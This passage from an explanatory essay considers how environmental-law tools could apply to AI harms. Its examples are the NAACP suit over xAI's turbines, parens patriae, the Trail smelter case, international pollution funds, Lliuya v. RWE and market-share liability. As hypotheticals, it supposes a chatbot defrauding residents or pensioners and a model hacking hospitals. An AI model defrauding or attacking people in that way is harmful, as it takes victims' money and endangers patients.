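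The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order better pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Penalties for a hundred days would total at most $12.4 million if the judge counted one violation a day, or $336 million if each of the 27 turbines counted separately. The penalties would not compensate residents, such as children with asthma. Residents have separately filed a class action over noise and vibration, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

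A victory would not necessarily close the plant either. Mississippi granted a permit for 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, and the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* describes the appeal that followed. The state's permit board upheld the permit in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

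A ruling against xAI would not make any developer liable for what a model does, because the turbines would emit the same pollution if they powered a steelworks. The suit does show that citizens need a right to sue before they can enforce a rule. The Clean Air Act requires a permit and lets private people sue a company that lacks one, while California's SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue a developer for breaking its safety rules.

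### States that sue for their people

A state can sometimes sue to protect the general health and welfare of its residents, a power called *parens patriae*. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), fumes from smelters in Tennessee were destroying forests and crops in Georgia. The US Supreme Court held that Georgia was entitled to an order limiting the fumes, even though it owned little of the damaged land.

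In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. Massachusetts was losing coastal land to the rising sea, and the Court held that this loss counted as an injury even though climate change affects everyone. It also held that states deserve special consideration when courts decide whether they have standing to sue.

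This could help when an AI system slightly harms many people. If a chatbot tricked a million Oregonians out of $20 each, hardly any would sue, but the state could seek an order to stop the fraud without finding every victim. The state would still have to trace the fraud to a company and show that the company had broken a law.

Residents may not get the money if the state wins. In 1998 tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and the states could spend most of it as they liked. Trustees under the Oil Pollution Act must spend the money they recover on restoration. Legislators could write a similar duty into an AI law, requiring the money to be spent, for example, on repairing damaged public software or compensating people who lost small sums.

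### Harm that crosses a border

In the 1920s a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Farmers there could not easily sue in British Columbia, whose courts traditionally refused to hear claims over damage to foreign land. The US government took up their complaint, and Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to 1932 and to let a tribunal decide the rest.

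The tribunal awarded another $78,000. In its final decision in 1941, it ordered limits on the smelter's emissions and held that no state may let its territory be used to injure another by fumes. This principle applied only to serious harm proved by "clear and convincing evidence". Washington's farmers benefited because both governments had agreed to the process and scientists could measure the gas. If a foreign model attacked a country's hospitals, that country would similarly need the developer's home government to cooperate.

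The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, developed the principle in two later documents:

- Its 2001 articles on prevention require states to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across borders from hazardous activities. Governments should approve such activities in advance, assess the risks and notify countries that might suffer. The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences".
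- Its 2006 principles on compensation call on states to ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate payment. They would make the operator liable without proof of fault, require it to have insurance or other financial cover, and add industry funds where appropriate.

Governments have not turned either document into a general treaty. The limit to physical consequences would also exclude much of the harm AI does. An accident that released a toxic gas would easily qualify, but a chatbot that defrauded pensioners abroad probably would not.

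In July 2025 the International Court of Justice concluded in an advisory opinion that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A state that breaches its duties may owe compensation if the link between the breach and the damage is sufficiently direct and certain. The opinion is not binding and concerns the environment, but a government could use its reasoning to argue that a country must supervise developers whose models endanger people abroad. That government would have trouble getting the court to hear a case against the United States, which withdrew its general acceptance of the court's authority in the 1980s.

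The international oil pollution funds are a more practical arrangement. They collect money from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea in member countries. Although the United States does not belong, the funds can still compensate people in member countries when a tanker's owner cannot pay enough. A group of countries could set up a similar fund for AI harms by charging large businesses that use AI within their borders. Such a fund would help victims more than it would improve safety, because foreign developers would bear the cost only indirectly.

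### A Peruvian farmer and a German power company

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, lives in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake that has grown as a glacier melted. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German electricity company that had never operated in Peru. He argued that RWE had produced 0.47% of the world's industrial greenhouse gases and should therefore pay 0.47% of the cost of protecting the town from a flood. With works estimated at about $4 million, that came to

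0.0047 × $4m = $18,800.

A court in Essen dismissed the claim, but the higher court in Hamm let it proceed and sent judges and experts to Peru. In May 2025 that court accepted that a large emitter can in principle be liable under German property law for its share of the cost of preventing such damage, even on the other side of the world. Lliuya still lost, because the court found only about a 1% chance that a flood would reach his house within 30 years and thought that even then it would do little damage. The court did not allow a further appeal.

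Lliuya's argument depended on greenhouse gases mixing in the air. Each ton has the same effect wherever it comes from, so a company's share of emissions is a fair estimate of its share of the warming. AI developers' outputs do not mix like this. If one developer's model hacks a hospital, the other developers have not caused a share of the attack.

Courts have occasionally divided liability by market share when nobody could identify the producer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her tumours on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she could not find out which had supplied her mother. California's highest court let her claim from several of them in proportion to their sales.

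A phishing victim might try the same argument against the main AI developers. The developers would answer that their models differ, with some refusing requests for phishing emails far more often than others, and that the scammer may have used none of them. Dividing damages by market share would also penalise the developer that had worked hardest to prevent fraud.

The idea that Lliuya could claim the cost of prevention before any flood is more promising. Suppose a hospital spends an extra $1 million on security because one developer released a powerful hacking model without safeguards. By similar reasoning, the hospital could ask the developer to contribute before any attack. It would need to show that the model had substantially increased the danger to that hospital in particular, and Lliuya's evidence fell short on this requirement.
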